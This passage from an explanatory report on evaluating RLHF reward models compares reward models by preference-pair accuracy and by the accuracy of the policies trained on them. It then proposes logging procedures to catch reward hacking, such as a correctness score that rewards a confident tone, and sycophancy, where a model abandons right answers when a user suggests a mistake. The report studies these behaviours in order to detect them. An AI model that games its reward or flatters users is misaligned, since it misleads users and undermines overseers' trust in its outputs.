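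A high score was less of a guarantee of good results with PPO, because results dropped when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, as the theorem suggests. Reward models also ranked responses from their own family slightly higher. So developers should probably test a reward model with the policy they plan to train.

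The CausalRM experiments include a striking example of how little accuracy can reveal. Yang and colleagues trained a policy with each of four reward models, two of which, GoalRM and InfoRM, use earlier methods for making reward models more robust. The table gives averages over the five unfamiliar mathematics datasets:

| Reward model | Its accuracy on preference pairs | Its policy's accuracy after PPO |
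|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models were within a point of each other in preference-pair accuracy, but their policies' scores were almost 39 points apart. InfoRM's policy scored far below the 80.0% of the fine-tuned model it started from. During training, InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the share of correct answers. Yang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and InfoRM's developers might have found settings that worked better. Even so, preference-pair accuracy did not predict the collapse.

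*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, provides the best direct comparison with human preferences. Its team trained policies using different reward models, had people on a public website vote between the policies' responses, and checked which measurements of the reward models had predicted those votes. A reward model's accuracy in matching people's choices was a good predictor, unlike its score on the original RewardBench.

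Testing whether a benchmark predicts people's votes is a big improvement on checking benchmarks only against each other. But the team trained its policies with DPO, which may give a policy fewer chances to exploit a reward model than a long run of PPO or GRPO. People can also vote for responses because they sound confident or flattering. A benchmark could therefore predict votes very well and still favour a reward model that had replaced one bias with another, so developers need to measure confidence and flattery separately.

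### A test for a three-score reward

Suppose a team averages scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and wants to correct a length bias. The following procedure combines the checks that Lamparth and colleagues recommend with measurements of each score. The numbers in it are suggestions.

1. Set aside 500 open-ended prompts, 1,000 factual questions with known answers, and a copy of those questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Never train on any of them.
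2. Train one policy with the original average and another with the corrected average. Use the same starting model and settings for both, and repeat each run with at least four random seeds.
3. Every 50 steps, have both policies respond to all the prompts, and log the measures in the table below.
4. Compare the policies at the same number of steps and at the same KL divergence from the starting model.
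5. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from another family.

| Measure | How to get it | Possible sign of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores | Log each one before averaging, with and without the correction | One score rises much faster than the others |
| Length | Count tokens, and correlate length with reward within each prompt | The correlation changes sign |
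| Confidence | Ask for a probability with each factual answer, and count hedges in open-ended responses | Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Sycophancy | Count right answers that become wrong when the user suggests a mistake | The share increases |
| Accuracy | Check factual answers against the key, and have people with search tools check some open-ended responses | Accuracy falls while the correctness score holds or rises |

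The team should also log how widely the combined score varies among responses to the same prompt, before and after the correction. If the correction widens that spread, the policy may have moved further simply because the reward became larger relative to the KL penalty.

Suppose the corrected policy writes responses that are 20% shorter and its average score is unchanged. Its correctness score has risen by 0.2, its stated confidence has risen by 5 points, and its checked accuracy has fallen by 6 points. The average would show nothing wrong, but the separate measures suggest that the correctness score is rewarding a confident tone, so the team should work on that score before training further.

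If accuracy falls but confidence and sycophancy stay the same, the correction may have removed useful detail. The team can then try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If one of these gives better accuracy than no correction, the original correction was too strong. If accuracy falls at every strength, the extra length was probably useful for this policy, and the team should look for a way to penalize padding without penalizing detail.

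With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points between two policies, if their errors are independent. A drop as large as the one on TriviaQA would be obvious, but detecting a drop of 2 points would take several thousand questions. Most of the other measures are easy to collect, because the reward model already calculates the scores and a program can count tokens.

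The log can't include a bias that nobody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, would not have had a column for goblins. The team should therefore save the full responses, compare how often each word and phrase appears under the two rewards, and have people read the responses that contain the words and phrases with the largest differences.
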